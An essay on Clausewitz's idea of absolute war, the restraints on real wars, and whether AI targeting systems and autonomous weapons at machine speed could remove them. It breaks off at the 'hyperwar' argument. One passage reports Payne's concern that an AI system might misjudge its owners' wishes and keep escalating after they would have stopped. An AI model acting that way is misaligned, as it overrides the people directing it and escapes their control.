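# AI, machine speed and Clausewitz's absolute war

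## What Clausewitz meant by absolute war

Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831) was a Prussian officer who fought in the wars against Napoleon and later tried to develop a general theory of war. His widow, Marie von Clausewitz, began to publish the manuscript in 1832 under the title *On War*. Soldiers still study it. The US Naval War College made it a key text in 1976, and the Air and Army war colleges had done the same by 1981, according to the historian Christopher Bassford's *Clausewitz and His Works*.

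Absolute war, one of the book's best-known ideas, is war as it would be if nothing outside the clash of forces limited it, so that each side went to the extreme. Clausewitz reached this idea by reasoning from the concept of fighting alone. Real war almost always falls short of it, and he attributed much of the difference to people and their politics. People hesitate, misjudge and wait, and governments seldom want anything enough to commit all their resources to it.

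Armed forces now use AI to find targets, recommend strikes and in some cases fire, at a pace that leaves people little time to weigh each step. If human slowness helped keep war from the extreme, faster machines might remove that restraint. Governments might instead reassert control, or never lose it. History, experiments and recent wars offer evidence about which is more likely, but the question makes sense only once it is clear what Clausewitz meant by the extreme, and his readers disagree about that.

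### A book its author did not finish

Some of the disagreement comes from the state of the text. Clausewitz never finished *On War*, though Marie von Clausewitz wrote in the *Preface to the First Edition* that it had filled almost all of her husband's last twelve years and that he had earnestly wanted to complete it. In the notice of 10 July 1827 that accompanies the work, he described the first six of its eight books as a mass "still in a manner without form", and his chapters for Book VIII as "merely a track, roughly cleared". He planned a revision that would distinguish wars that aim to overthrow the enemy from wars that aim only at some conquests on the enemy's frontier, and would treat war throughout as a continuation of state policy by other means. He warned that if he died before finishing it, what he left would be open to endless misconceptions.

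Clausewitz died of cholera four years later. He left another note, undated, in which he wrote that he considered only the first chapter of Book I finished. The historian Azar Gat argued that this note was older than the one of 1827, which would mean that Clausewitz had time to revise most of the book. Donker (2016), in *The Genesis of Clausewitz's On War Reconsidered*, compared the surviving manuscripts in Berlin and Koblenz and concluded that the undated note was the later one. The fair copy of Book I that Clausewitz had in July 1827 contains an older first chapter, which he later rewrote completely. He is unlikely to have called that chapter the only finished one when he was about to replace it.

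Clausewitz's two main discussions of extreme war are in the opening chapter of Book I and in Book VIII. The opening chapter is probably late work and the closest thing to his settled opinion, while Book VIII contains sketches he intended to rework.

### From a duel to three extremes

Clausewitz begins his argument in *On War* with the duel. War, he writes, is "nothing but a duel on an extensive scale", and he asks the reader to picture two wrestlers, each trying to throw the other and so leave him unable to resist. War is therefore "an act of violence intended to compel our opponent to fulfil our will". Violence is the means and the enemy's submission is the purpose. Only disarming the enemy makes his submission certain, so in theory disarming him replaces submission as the purpose. This reasoning leaves out what the two sides were quarrelling about, and Clausewitz brings that back only several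 sections later.

Clausewitz then looks at how the wrestlers affect each other. He uses the term "reciprocal action" for the way each side's effort compels the other to match or exceed it, and he finds it in the use of force, the aim and the amount of effort.

Clausewitz argued that if one side uses force without regard to bloodshed and the other holds back, the first gains the advantage. The other then has to follow, and the only limit on either side is its opponent's strength. He rejected the hope that a skilful general might disarm an enemy without much bloodshed, because he thought that in something as dangerous as war, mistakes made out of kindness are the worst. He knew that civilised states often spare prisoners and towns, but he attributed this to their social conditions, which shape war from outside, and he thought it absurd to include moderation in the concept of war itself.

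Fear leads each side to escalate its aims. "As long as the enemy is not defeated, he may defeat me", Clausewitz writes, and a victorious enemy would dictate terms. An opponent who is not helpless can still hope that his luck will change, so each side must try to disarm the other, even if it wanted very little when the fighting began.

Each side in a war escalates because it sets its effort by estimating the other's power of resistance. That power is the product of the enemy's means and the strength of his will. A state can roughly count the means, but can only guess at the will from the strength of the motive behind it. It then raises its own means until they exceed its estimate. The enemy does the same, and his increase makes the state's first estimate too low.

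In modern terms, the common structure is that each side's best answer to any level of effort is a somewhat higher level, so the two cannot both stop until they exhaust their means. This holds even if neither side is bloodthirsty. *Clausewitz's Categories of War and the Supersession of 'Absolute War'* (Bassford 2022) adds that opponents who understand this logic will each gather all their power beforehand and try to disarm the other with one overwhelming blow, rather than escalate gradually, because each knows that the other will match a partial effort.

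Clausewitz's remarks on weapons in this part of *On War* bear on later arguments about machines. "Violence arms itself with the inventions of Art and Science", he writes, and he takes gunpowder and the steady improvement of firearms as proof that civilisation had done nothing to weaken the tendency to destroy an adversary. He treats new weapons as products of the contest, and he derives none of the three extremes from any particular weapon.

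The other remark concerns feeling. Some theorists of his day had begun to think that civilised war would lose its passions until armies became unnecessary and comparing their strengths would be enough, "a kind of algebraic action". Clausewitz thought they had learned better from the campaigns of 1813 to 1815. He argued that if war is an act of force, it engages the feelings, and does so more strongly when the interests at stake are more important and lasting. In his theory, then, people's passions escalate war, though people also restrain it. A machine that took their place might remove some of both effects.

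### When a real war would go to the extreme

Having built this argument, Clausewitz turns on it. A mind reasoning in the abstract cannot stop short of the extreme, but a government that took the result as an instruction would have only a "paper law". It would waste strength, and it would need an effort of will out of proportion to what it wanted. The "human mind would hardly submit itself to this kind of logical chimera". The deduction also supposes that both sides strive for perfection and attain it. Would that ever happen? It would, he answers, on three conditions:

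1. The war is a completely isolated act, which breaks out suddenly and has no connection with the earlier history of the states.
2. A single decision, or several at the same moment, settles it.
3. Its result is complete in itself, and no calculation about the political situation afterwards reacts upon the fighting.

He denies each of them. On isolation, he points out that the two opponents are never strangers. Each can judge what the other will do from what he is and does today, so neither has to assume the worst that logic allows. War also takes time to break out and spread. People on both sides fall short of perfection, and their failings moderate the war.

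Clausewitz discusses the condition about a single blow at the greatest length. If one decision settled everything, a state could never repair an omission, and its preparations would naturally tend to the extreme. Its only guide in the real world would be whatever it knew of the enemy's preparations. If the result comes instead from several successive acts, both sides can use each act to gauge the next. Clausewitz thought that wars must take this second form because states cannot use all their resources at once. A government can put all its mobile forces into action together, but not its fortresses, rivers, mountains and people, unless the country is so small that the opening act of the war takes in the whole of it. Allies come in when it suits them, often late, and sometimes in order to restore the balance. People also dislike making excessive efforts, and the chance of a later decision gives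 them an excuse to hold something back. Their restraint gives the enemy a reason to hold back too, so reciprocal action can reduce effort as well as increase it.

Clausewitz argues briefly that the result of a war is not always final. A defeated state often sees its defeat as a passing evil that later politics may repair, and both sides fight less intensely because they know this. The claim is a little too general. Bassford points to the Carthaginians, whose city Rome destroyed, as a possible exception.

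Clausewitz presents the three conditions together, then argues that the failure of each one restrains war in its own way. An invention that allowed one blow to settle a war would remove only the restraint that comes from successive acts. The opponents would still know each other's history, and the loser might still expect to recover.

### Bonaparte and the ideal that was nearly reached

Book VIII, however, suggests that states can meet the extreme in practice. In its second chapter, *Absolute and Real War*, Clausewitz compares most wars to two charged bodies that stay apart and discharge in small shocks. He says they are insulated by the state's many interests and circumstances and by the inconsistency of the people who run it. One might doubt that war's absolute character had any basis in reality, he writes, if his own generation had not seen warfare appear in "absolute completeness". The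 French Revolution prepared the way, and Bonaparte then brought war to this point by waging it "without slackening for a moment until the enemy was prostrated". His enemies struck back with almost as little pause.

Clausewitz concluded that war can be war "in a greater, sometimes in a lesser degree", and that a student of it should always keep the absolute form in view as a standard and come close to it "where he can, or where he must". Judging all wars by Bonaparte's would have made theory tidier, but he would have had to reject nearly every war between Alexander's time and Bonaparte's, apart from some Roman campaigns, and the next ten years might still bring another war of the old kind. He kept the absolute form as a standard for practical reasons, asking whether Prussia would have marched into revolutionary France with 70,000 men if it had foreseen a reaction strong enough to overturn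 the European balance of power, or gone to war in 1806 with 100,000 if it had supposed that the first pistol shot would set off a mine beneath it.

If absolute war is an abstraction, Napoleon cannot have waged it, and it is hard to see how he could have come close. Hugh Smith, in Military Strategy Magazine's *The Continuing Relevance of Clausewitz*, says Clausewitz "lapses" when admiration for Napoleon leads him to say that he has seen absolute war. Smith prefers the translation "pure war", on the model of Kant's way of isolating the essence of a thing. Pure war has no soldiers, statesmen or friction in it, so nobody can find it in the world.

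The chapter itself allows a more charitable reading, in which Bonaparte's wars came closer to the absolute standard without reaching it, as ice comes closer than gravel to the frictionless surface of a physics textbook. Clausewitz concedes that even under Bonaparte, war took its form from the ideas, feelings and circumstances that happened to prevail. On this reading, circumstances still shaped Bonaparte's wars, but for a time they pushed in the same direction as the logic of absolute war.

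Bonaparte's wars came near the extreme in their pace, energy and determination to break the opposing army, but they fell far short of the three conditions in Book I. They grew out of one another over two decades, no single blow settled them, and Prussia, crushed in 1806, was fighting him again in 1813. His political aims towards the other great powers were also fairly restrained. Bassford points out that Prussia lost territory and power after its defeat but kept its dynasty.

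In a later chapter of Book VIII, which Bassford quotes, Clausewitz denies that the French government had shaken off political control. He attributes the new energy of war to "the new political conditions which the French Revolution created". Bassford also explains the change without reference to weapons, saying that the Revolution brought energy and Napoleon brought competence. So in the case Clausewitz thought closest to absolute war, politics had pushed war towards the extreme.

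### One concept or two

Bassford has a more radical solution to the puzzle. He argues that the "absolute war" of Book VIII is an early concept that Clausewitz abandoned, and that Book I contains a different one, which Bassford calls "ideal war".

On his reading, absolute war was real or very nearly so. It stood at the top of a single scale, with feeble "wars of observation" at the bottom, and commanders were supposed to get as close to the top as they could. Ideal war is a pure exercise in logic, with two identical opponents acting outside time, space and politics. Clausewitz constructs it in order to argue against it from section 6 onwards. Only its military aim of disarming the opponent carries over into real war, and this can mean merely leaving his forces unable to keep fighting. Either side may adopt that aim or instead try to wear the enemy down until he gives up some limited object.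 By the time he rewrote Book I, Clausewitz had come to respect this second approach as a legitimate way of making war.

Bassford's evidence rests largely on where the term appears. He counts nineteen uses of "absolute war" or a direct equivalent in *On War*, all but two in Book VIII. The term does not appear in Book I or in the note of 1827. It also stops appearing partway through Book VIII and is absent from the last chapter, which covers how to plan a war for the enemy's complete defeat.

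Most scholars treat the two passages as versions of one idea. Bassford names Hew Strachan, Jon Sumida, Jan Willem Honig and W. B. Gallie among them, and admits that he once made the same assumption. Strachan writes that "the idea of absolute war permeates Book I, Chapter 1". The text gives this view some support. In the heading of section 10 of that chapter, Clausewitz contrasts the probabilities of real life with "the Extreme and the Absolute". He also opens the Bonaparte chapter in Book VIII by referring back to "the first chapter", and says that Napoleonic warfare leads us back to the original conception of war. But this cross-reference is weak evidence if Donker is right about the manuscripts, because the first chapter that existed when Clausewitz sketched Book VIII may well have been an older version that he later replaced.

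Donker also examined a set of 177 aphorisms, which he takes to be the first draft of *On War* from about 1816 and 1817, and found no distinction there between absolute and real war. Clausewitz must have arrived at the distinction later, but this does not settle whether he then changed his mind. The translator's notes to Kondylis's *Theory of War* outline a development much like the one Bassford describes, from an early Napoleonic "absolute war" to a pure concept that is present in all wars.

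Bassford acknowledges that his reconstruction rests on terminology and logic, because the documents that could prove it do not exist and perhaps never did. His preferred label, "ideal war," occurs only once in the standard English translation. Still, he seems right that the two passages describe different things, since Clausewitz advises commanders to approach one and calls the other a chimera. It is much harder to say whether Clausewitz consciously discarded the earlier idea or never got round to reconciling it with the later one.

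Neither idea is the same as total war, a phrase commentators often attach to Clausewitz. Bassford associates total war with Erich Ludendorff, who directed the German war effort in the second half of the First World War and wanted politics and the economy wholly subordinate to the military effort. Ludendorff knew he was contradicting *On War*, and wrote that "All theories of Clausewitz have to be thrown overboard!"

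### What a technology would have to change

The claim that a technology could make war absolute may be very strong or fairly modest, and the dispute over Clausewitz's texts helps to distinguish the two.

The strong claim is that a war could reach the extreme of Book I. Its defender would have to show a war that is unconnected to earlier events, is decided by a single blow, and has a result nobody expects to revise. Nuclear weapons are the natural test. Bassford considers the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the American plan for nuclear war from 1961 to 2003, and concludes that even its full execution would have fallen short. The missiles and bombers would still have needed time to reach their targets, and that no president ever ordered the plan carried out suggests that politics still constrained war. He values ideal war as a benchmark that no invention can make obsolete. But then the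 strong claim fails almost by definition, and we learn little about how dangerous a new weapon is by refuting it.

The modest claim is that a technology brings real wars closer to the extreme than they would otherwise come, and evidence can support or weaken it. A fair test has to hold politics constant, because Bonaparte's case shows how far political change alone can intensify a war. It also has to identify which restraint the technology weakens. Speed most directly affects whether one blow, or several at once, can decide a war, and how suddenly a war can begin. It is less obvious how speed could erase what two governments already know about each other, or make a defeated state accept its defeat, although some writers now argue that AI meets all three of Clausewitz's conditions.

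For most practical purposes, the modest claim is the one worth testing, because a war can be catastrophic well short of the logical extreme. In Clausewitz's account, people both restrain war and inflame it, so the result of the test depends on which human tasks machines take over.

### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

Military AI covers a good deal of dull work, such as maintenance schedules and translation. Two kinds of system matter most for escalation.

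A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions and leaves formal approval to a person. A typical targeting system takes in drone video, satellite images, radar tracks or intercepted communications. It picks out objects or people that resemble what its operators are looking for and ranks them by priority. An analyst or officer reviews the result, and someone with the authority approves or rejects a strike. A separate weapon carries out any approved strike. Other systems, used at headquarters, compare possible plans or predict an enemy's response.

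The human role here is to judge the recommendation, but the amount of judgment involved varies enormously. An officer with an hour, access to the underlying images and real freedom to refuse is making a decision, while one with twenty seconds and a long queue of further recommendations may do little more than confirm what the software proposed. The formal approval looks the same on paper in both cases. People also tend to trust automated advice too readily, which psychologists call automation bias, and haste makes this tendency harder to resist.

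An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated it. The idea is older than current AI. Some warships carry guns with an automatic mode that detects an incoming missile by radar, tracks it and fires, because a sailor would be too slow. Some loitering munitions circle over an area until their sensors detect a radar signal of the right type, then dive on its source.

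People are still involved in these cases, but they make most of their decisions earlier. Designers choose what the sensors will treat as a target, and a commander chooses where and for how long to switch the weapon on. This is delegation in advance, which means authorizing a system or a subordinate beforehand to act if stated conditions are met. An operator may also watch the weapon at work and be able to stop it. Military writers describe a person who must approve each attack as "in the loop", one who supervises and can intervene as "on the loop", and one who can do neither as "out of the loop". The same weapon may allow more than one of these arrangements, depending on the mode its crew selects.

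Machine speed is a tempo of sensing, deciding and acting too fast for a person to weigh each step. Decision compression is the shortening of the time between detecting something and having to act on it. The enemy's weapons can cause it as easily as one's own software can. For example, a faster missile shortens the defender's time even if the defender has no AI. Compression strengthens the case for delegating more to an autonomous weapon in advance. With a decision-support system, a person still makes the final decision but has less time to make it.

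## What holds real wars back

Faster decisions can weaken a restraint on war only if that restraint needs time to work. Some of the restraints Clausewitz described need months. Others come from terrain, weapons or what governments want, and would survive much faster decisions. He never listed them all together. They appear in four of the eight books of *On War*, which he wrote at different times, and they overlap.

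### Knowledge, reserves and recovery

Clausewitz found the first few restraints by denying that real wars meet his three conditions for an extreme war. Since opponents know something about each other, they need not prepare for the worst. If a neighbour has backed down in earlier quarrels and has so far called up only a few regiments, a government can prepare for a modest war. Most of this knowledge builds up over years of peace, so the government still has it after a sudden attack. But it learns how far the enemy means to go this time by watching the war spread, and it would have little chance to do that if the war spread within an hour.

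Reserves restrain a war only if it lasts long enough for them to arrive. Clausewitz accepts that if states could raise all their means at once, every war would shrink to a single decision or several simultaneous ones, because the loser would have too little left for another. Fortresses, populations and allies prevent this because they take effect slowly. He adds that this slower part of a country's strength is often larger than people suppose, and can restore the balance after a very heavy first defeat. He gives no figures, but raising a population or persuading an ally plainly takes weeks or months. But he also thinks that the bigger the first decision is, the more it influences later ones, so a state has good reason to try hard to win it, even if the hope of a second chance tempts it to hold back.

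A government fights less desperately as soon as it expects to recover from defeat. Speed alone does not change that expectation. This restraint would fail if the government expected defeat to leave no state to rebuild.

### Why armies stand still

Clausewitz gives much more space to the suspension of action, a pause in the fighting while the war continues. He distinguishes it from slowness. Every act of war takes time, and a slow general takes longer because he would act badly if he hurried. Clausewitz counts that time as part of the act. A suspension is time beyond it, when neither side is doing much. The distinction matters for any argument about speed because faster equipment shortens the act but may not shorten the suspension, since a general who can reach the enemy quickly may still have a reason to wait.

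At first sight, neither side in a war should have a reason to wait. Clausewitz compares armies that stop fighting to two wrestlers who stay clasped together for hours without moving, and war to a wound-up clock, which ought to run down steadily. The only motive for waiting is the hope of a better moment, but if waiting helps one side it must hurt the other, which should therefore strike now. Equal strength does not explain waiting either, because the side that wants to take something gains nothing by standing still. If neither side expects its position to change, they ought to make peace.

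In Clausewitz's example, one state conquers a province, which is all it wanted, and stops. Its opponent refuses to accept the loss but will be in better shape to fight in four weeks, so it waits too. The conqueror should then attack again at once, before its opponent is ready, so by this reasoning one side should always be fighting.

Unbroken fighting of this kind would drive war back towards the extreme. It would inflame feelings on both sides. It would also link cause and effect more closely, so that each act mattered more and carried more danger. An army beaten on Monday would have to fight again on Tuesday, before it had time to replace its losses or work out what went wrong.

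Yet Clausewitz found that, across military history, "standing still and doing nothing" was an army's normal condition in war. Either the theory of absolute war was wrong or something was keeping armies from acting.

### Defence, ignorance and fear

Clausewitz's best explanation for what holds real wars back is that defence is stronger than attack. It may suit one side to be attacked today rather than in four weeks, but it does not follow that this side should attack today, because it would then give up the advantage of defending.

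Both sides have reason to wait whenever the gap between their strengths is smaller than the advantage of defence. Suppose A has a strength of 100 and B has 90, and defending adds 20 to either. If A attacks, it brings 100 against 110. If B attacks, it brings 90 against 120. Neither has a good prospect in attack, although A is stronger. In Book III, Clausewitz calls the advantage of defence *b* and points out that it counts twice against the attacker, who gives it up himself and hands it to his enemy. The difference between *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* is 2*b*. In the example, A has a margin of 30 when it defends and a deficit of 10 when it attacks, a difference of 40.

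The same calculation applies to the four weeks. If B expects reinforcements that will raise its strength to 105, time favours B, but A still does better to wait, even though its position will worsen. Attacking today would pit A's 100 against B's defensive strength of 110, while B, even with its reinforcements, would have to attack with 105 against A's defensive strength of 120.

An article in Military Strategy Magazine attributes the greater strength of defence to the defender's aim, since preserving oneself takes less effort than taking something. Clausewitz also gives practical reasons in his sketches for Book VII. The defender has chosen and prepared his ground, his fortresses and supplies are close by, and he can more often count on the local people and on allies. A pause that rests on these advantages can last as long as they do, even if neither commander is slow or frightened. But it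 also depends on weapons, and a later editor added a reminder to the English text that Clausewitz wrote before long-range weapons. A weapon that made *b* very small would remove this reason for waiting, and one that made it negative would favour whoever struck first.

Clausewitz next attributes pauses in war to ignorance. A commander knows his own position fairly well but his opponent's only through unreliable reports, so he may hold back because he wrongly thinks the enemy is the one who should attack. Both commanders may even believe that delay helps them, when it can help only one. Such a pause lasts until better information arrives.

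Clausewitz saw a gap in this argument. Ignorance can make a general attack too early as easily as too late, so by itself it would not slow a war down. He therefore adds that people overestimate an opponent's strength more often than they underestimate it, but his only support for this is an appeal to human nature. In his own favourite example, Prussia made the opposite mistake, going to war in 1806 with no idea what the French could do to it. The claim may still be true of most commanders most of the time, but even then ignorance is a much less dependable restraint than strong defences.

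In Book III, Clausewitz puts fear ahead of ignorance and defence. He describes a "natural timidity and want of resolution", a kind of inertia that comes from dread of danger and of responsibility. In war, ordinary people seem to become harder to move. The purpose of the war seldom moves them enough, so they stay where they are unless an enterprising commander, or a superior who will hold them to account, keeps pushing them.

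In the first chapter of Book I, which he wrote later, Clausewitz names only defence and ignorance as causes of pauses, and no longer lists fear separately. Fear still appears there in part, as the dislike of great exertion and the habit of overrating the enemy. It takes less time to work than the other restraints, perhaps only a moment, but it works only on a person who faces the danger or will have to answer for the result, and who still has a choice to make.

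### Exhaustion and weak motives

Armies also stop because they are tired and hungry. Clausewitz writes that no attack can continue without "stages of rest", and that the attacker must defend himself during each one, usually in a bad place. In the twelve hours after a day's work, the defender rests in a position he knows, while the attacker camps on ground he doesn't know. If the attacker stays longer to wait for food and fresh troops, he is highly exposed.

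The attacker also grows weaker as he advances. He loses men to battle and sickness, leaves others behind to guard his supply routes and besiege fortresses, and moves further from his depots. His allies may drop out. A few attacks lead straight to peace, but most reach what Clausewitz calls the culminating point, where the attacker has just enough strength left to hold what he has taken and wait for terms. If he goes further, the counterattack is usually much heavier than his own attack. These limits are physical, and faster decisions at headquarters do not supply the troops with food.

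Clausewitz doubted that fear, ignorance and strong defences could explain the longest pauses. In older wars over minor interests, troops were inactive for nine-tenths of their time under arms. He put this down mainly to politics. Some of these wars were little more than armed neutrality. Others were threats meant to support a negotiation, or treaty obligations that a government met with as little effort as possible.

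In Book I Clausewitz turns this into a general rule. The less a state demands, the less its enemy will do to resist, and the less effort the state itself then needs. It will also give up a small aim more readily. Here, too, reciprocal action reduces the effort on both sides. But Clausewitz does not think the size of the political aim reliably predicts how much effort a war will draw. Different peoples can react differently to the same aim, and where two states already hate each other, a trifling quarrel can produce "a perfect explosion".

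This restraint also lasts only if both sides observe it. Clausewitz warns that leisurely campaigning depends on an unspoken condition that the adversary does no better. Frederick the Great broke that condition against the Austrians, and revolutionary France broke it against nearly everyone. A slight blow may then bring down a government used to half-hearted war, because it cannot quickly learn to fight with full effort.

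### Time to repair a mistake

A pause between battles dilutes the action with time, as Clausewitz puts it. It also checks the sense of danger and gives the side that has lost ground a better chance to regain it. The longer and more frequent the pauses, the more easily a general can repair an error.

A general who can correct a mistake next month can act on what is probable and keep his effort well below the maximum, whereas one whose mistake would be final has to insure himself against everything by using all he has. Clausewitz calls the first general bolder, meaning that he dares to commit less than the worst case would require.

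This restraint depends on time more directly than the others do. It works only if a commander has enough time to notice a mistake, understand it and act on it before the enemy makes it permanent.

Clausewitz distinguishes periods of rest, in which neither side is trying to change much, from periods of tension, in which one side is pursuing a new aim and the other is resisting. The same act has far larger effects under tension. In his view, the cannonade at Valmy in 1792, where the French faced a Prussian invasion, decided more than the battle of Hochkirch in 1758. A single false march may be decisive under tension, while in a period of rest only a glaring error will prompt the enemy to act.

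The pauses are shortest when they would be most useful. Strong feelings and powerful motives give a war more energy, which shortens its periods of inactivity. Clausewitz saw this in Bonaparte's campaigns, long before automation, though he was still certain that long pauses would interrupt even the new kind of war.

### Friction

Friction is the accumulated accidents, errors, fatigue and confusion that make war in practice differ from war on paper. Clausewitz writes, "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult". He compares a general to a traveller who expects to finish his day's journey with two easy stages on the high road. The traveller finds no fresh horses, or bad ones, then hills, poor roads and a dark night, and is glad to find even a miserable lodging.

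Fog hides the enemy, keeps a battery from firing at the right moment and stops a report from reaching the general. Rain makes a three-hour march take eight hours, and cavalry gets stuck in the mud. An army is made up entirely of individuals, even though it looks like a simple machine, and the least important man in a battalion can delay the whole unit. Danger and physical exertion make all this worse. Clausewitz writes that countless minor incidents "combine to lower the general level of performance", in the more modern translation in the Dupuy Institute's *Human Factors In Warfare* (2017).

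Friction begins after a commander has given an order, whereas a pause begins when he decides to wait or cannot decide. Friction also differs from ignorance, since a general may know exactly where the enemy is and still arrive five hours late. Pauses can restrain a war only when there is time for them, while friction uses up time and can hamper even a very short operation.

Friction restrains war by keeping an army from delivering the full force it has on paper, but it does not make anyone want less from the war. A commander with an iron will can overcome it, though he wears out his own army along with the obstacles. Clausewitz thought that only experience of war reduces friction, and that peacetime exercises are a weak substitute.

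Clausewitz used "friction" in more than one sense. In the last chapter of Book I, he groups danger, exertion, poor information and friction proper under "general friction". Watts, a retired American air force officer, extends the list to eight sources in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (2004), adding chance, the enemy's independent decisions, the physical and political limits on the use of force, and any mismatch between a war's ends and its means. He acknowledges that this goes well beyond the usual readings of Clausewitz.

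His list is a useful catalogue of what can go wrong, but it defines friction too broadly for comparing restraints. If political limits are friction, then so is almost everything that separates real war from absolute war, and nobody could ask whether an invention had reduced one kind of restraint and left another alone. That question is still relevant, since Gardner (2024) argues in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* that new sensors, networks and computers reduce some aspects of friction and amplify others. Clausewitz himself, in Book VIII, names the "inertia and friction" of war's parts separately from the inconsistency and timidity of the human mind.

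### The non-conducting medium

Clausewitz's earliest known use of the word "friction" is in a letter of September 1806 to his future wife, which Watts quotes. He complained that constant friction with other people's opinions was paralysing his teacher, Gerhard von Scharnhorst. The Prussian army then had three commanders-in-chief and two chiefs of staff. Less than three weeks later, the French destroyed it at Jena and Auerstedt.

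In Book VIII, Clausewitz describes something similar on the scale of a whole state. He says the causes of pauses are "not nearly sufficient" to explain why most wars look so unlike the pure idea of war. He compares the two sides to charged bodies and asks what "non-conducting medium" keeps them from discharging fully. His answer is the state's many interests and circumstances, which stop it from following the logic of hostility to its conclusion, as it might if only a few simple considerations were involved.

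People act more on the ideas and feelings of the moment than on strict deduction, and they hardly notice their own inconsistency. Even if the person who decides on war sees everything clearly and never loses sight of the aim, he still needs the rest of the state, and the others may not see it as he does. Treasury officials might worry about debts, villagers might want their men home for the harvest, and a general might want to guard his reputation. Moving them all would take a force strong enough to overcome the inertia of the whole mass, and Clausewitz thought that such a force seldom appears in full. The result is a half-and-half war, and inconsistency on one side is enough to produce it.

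Clausewitz does not discuss how much time this restraint takes, and the answer seems to depend on when the other people get involved. If they have to agree to each step during a crisis, they need time to hear of it and object, and a ruler who must answer within minutes will leave them out. But much of the restraint is already in place by then, because their limits on taxes, conscription and the size of the army determine how much force the ruler can use on the first day, however quickly he decides. A political upheaval can remove these limits without changing the pace of decisions, as the French Revolution did when it put the energies of a whole nation behind the war.

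### Long enough to be guided

In section 23 of the opening chapter, Clausewitz argues that real war, whether it runs its course quickly or slowly, always lasts long enough for someone to influence its direction, and so remains "subject to the will of a guiding intelligence". He describes it as a pulsation of violence rather than a single discharge, at times strong enough to overcome inertia and friction and at times too weak to have any effect. He rejects as "radically false" the view that war is a complete and unrestrained expression of force, which policy would start and then lose control of, as one loses control of a mine once it has gone off.

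This claim depends on the earlier restraints. Political leaders can steer a war because reserves arrive late, attacks run out of strength and armies stop to wait. Without those delays, a government might have no chance to hold back even if it had good reasons to.

Clausewitz doesn't say how long a war must last for a government to guide it. The government needs enough time to hear what has happened, decide, and get an order to the troops before the fighting produces a result that nobody can reverse. In his day messages travelled at the speed of a horse, so guidance was slow, but armies marched on foot and their results were usually slow as well. The length of the whole war is a poor measure of whether a government has enough time, because a war can last for years and still contain ten minutes that no government had time to influence.

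"Always" is therefore a generalisation from the wars Clausewitz knew. He also qualifies it, writing that policy must exert a continuous influence, but only as far as the nature of the forces it has released will permit, and that the political aim has to adapt to the available means.

Political guidance does not have to moderate a war. A government with plenty of time may still order the enemy's destruction. The stronger the motives for a war, the closer it comes to its abstract form and the less political it appears, though Clausewitz insists that it is just as political as a feeble one.

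Clausewitz did not sort his restraints by what they depend on, and several fit under more than one heading, but a rough classification looks like this:

| Restraint | Source in *On War* | Depends mainly on | Time it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents know each other | Book I, ch. 1, § 7 | Politics, time | Years of earlier dealings; some observation during the war |
| States cannot use all their forces at once | Book I, ch. 1, § 8 | Material limits, time, human feeling | Weeks or months |
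| Defeat is seldom final | Book I, ch. 1, § 9 | Politics | None during the war; the loser only has to expect recovery |
| Defence is stronger than attack | Book I, ch. 1, §§ 16–17; Book III, ch. 16 | Material limits | None; lasts as long as the advantage |
| Commanders know too little | Book I, ch. 1, § 18; Book III, ch. 16 | Ignorance, human feeling | Lasts until better information arrives |
| Fear and indecision | Book III, ch. 16 | Human feeling | Perhaps a moment, if a person still has a choice |
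| The attacker tires and weakens | Book VII, chs. 2, 4 and 5 | Material limits | Hours for rest, longer for supplies |
| Weak political motives | Book I, ch. 1, § 11; Book III, ch. 16 | Politics, human feeling | None; both sides must share them |
| Commanders can repair errors | Book I, ch. 1, §§ 18–19 | Time | Long enough to notice and correct the error |
| Friction | Book I, ch. 7 | Material limits, ignorance, human feeling | None; it uses time up |
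| The non-conducting medium | Book VIII, ch. 2 | Politics, human feeling | Little if settled before the war; more if others must agree during it |
| Political guidance | Book I, ch. 1, § 23 | Politics, time | Long enough for a report, a decision and an order |

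## The argument that machine speed removes the restraints

Many of the restraints Clausewitz described work through people. A general waits because he is tired, afraid or badly informed, and while he waits his government can think again. Writers who expect AI to make war more extreme argue that machines will take over the work in which people hesitate, and that rivalry will stop governments from leaving that work to anyone slower. At its strongest, the argument has five steps:

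1. Much of the gap between real war and absolute war comes from human slowness, ignorance, fear and fatigue.
2. AI systems can find the enemy, choose targets and direct attacks with far less of each.
3. A force that lets them do so will usually beat a force that makes them wait for people.
4. Rival governments know this, so each will delegate, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did.
5. Once both sides have delegated, each side's systems answer the other's before anyone can reconsider, and reciprocal action has little left to check it.

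Parts of this argument are older than modern AI. Owen, in *The velocity of war and why faster isn't always smarter*, recalls that the French theorist Paul Virilio argued almost fifty years ago that power belongs to whoever moves fastest from identifying a target to hitting it. Payne (2018), a scholar of strategy at King's College London, gives the version closest to Clausewitz in *Artificial Intelligence*. He accepts that each side's abilities and aims have always limited real wars, but he thinks wars involving AI "need not be subject to the same limitations". An AI system might misjudge what its owners want and go on escalating after they would have stopped. He argues that nuclear weapons changed strategy less than this, because people still made the decisions. Those people were frightened and confused in the crises over Berlin and Cuba, but he doesn't think their fear was necessarily a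 weakness.

Each claim about AI bears on particular restraints and on one or more of Clausewitz's three conditions for an extreme war:

| Claim about AI | Restraints it would weaken | Condition it would bring closer |
|---|---|---|
| It decides and acts almost at once | Pauses, time to repair errors, political guidance | A sudden, isolated outbreak; a single decision |
| It reduces ignorance of the enemy | Hesitation through poor information | A single decision, because commanders stop waiting for news |
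| It feels no fear and does not tire | Timidity, the attacker's need for rest | A single decision, because attacks run on without a break |
| It can direct many attacks together | The inability to use all forces at once | Several decisions at the same moment |
| It gives the winner a lasting lead | The loser's hope of recovery | A final result |

### Hyperwar and the battlefield singularity

John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, a technology executive, gave the argument its best-known label, "hyperwar", in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute (2017). They redefined this old word as conflict in which human decisions are "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, the military's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. People would give broad instructions, and machines would plan, make thousands of individual decisions and adapt as the fighting changed, so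 that each cycle took almost no time.

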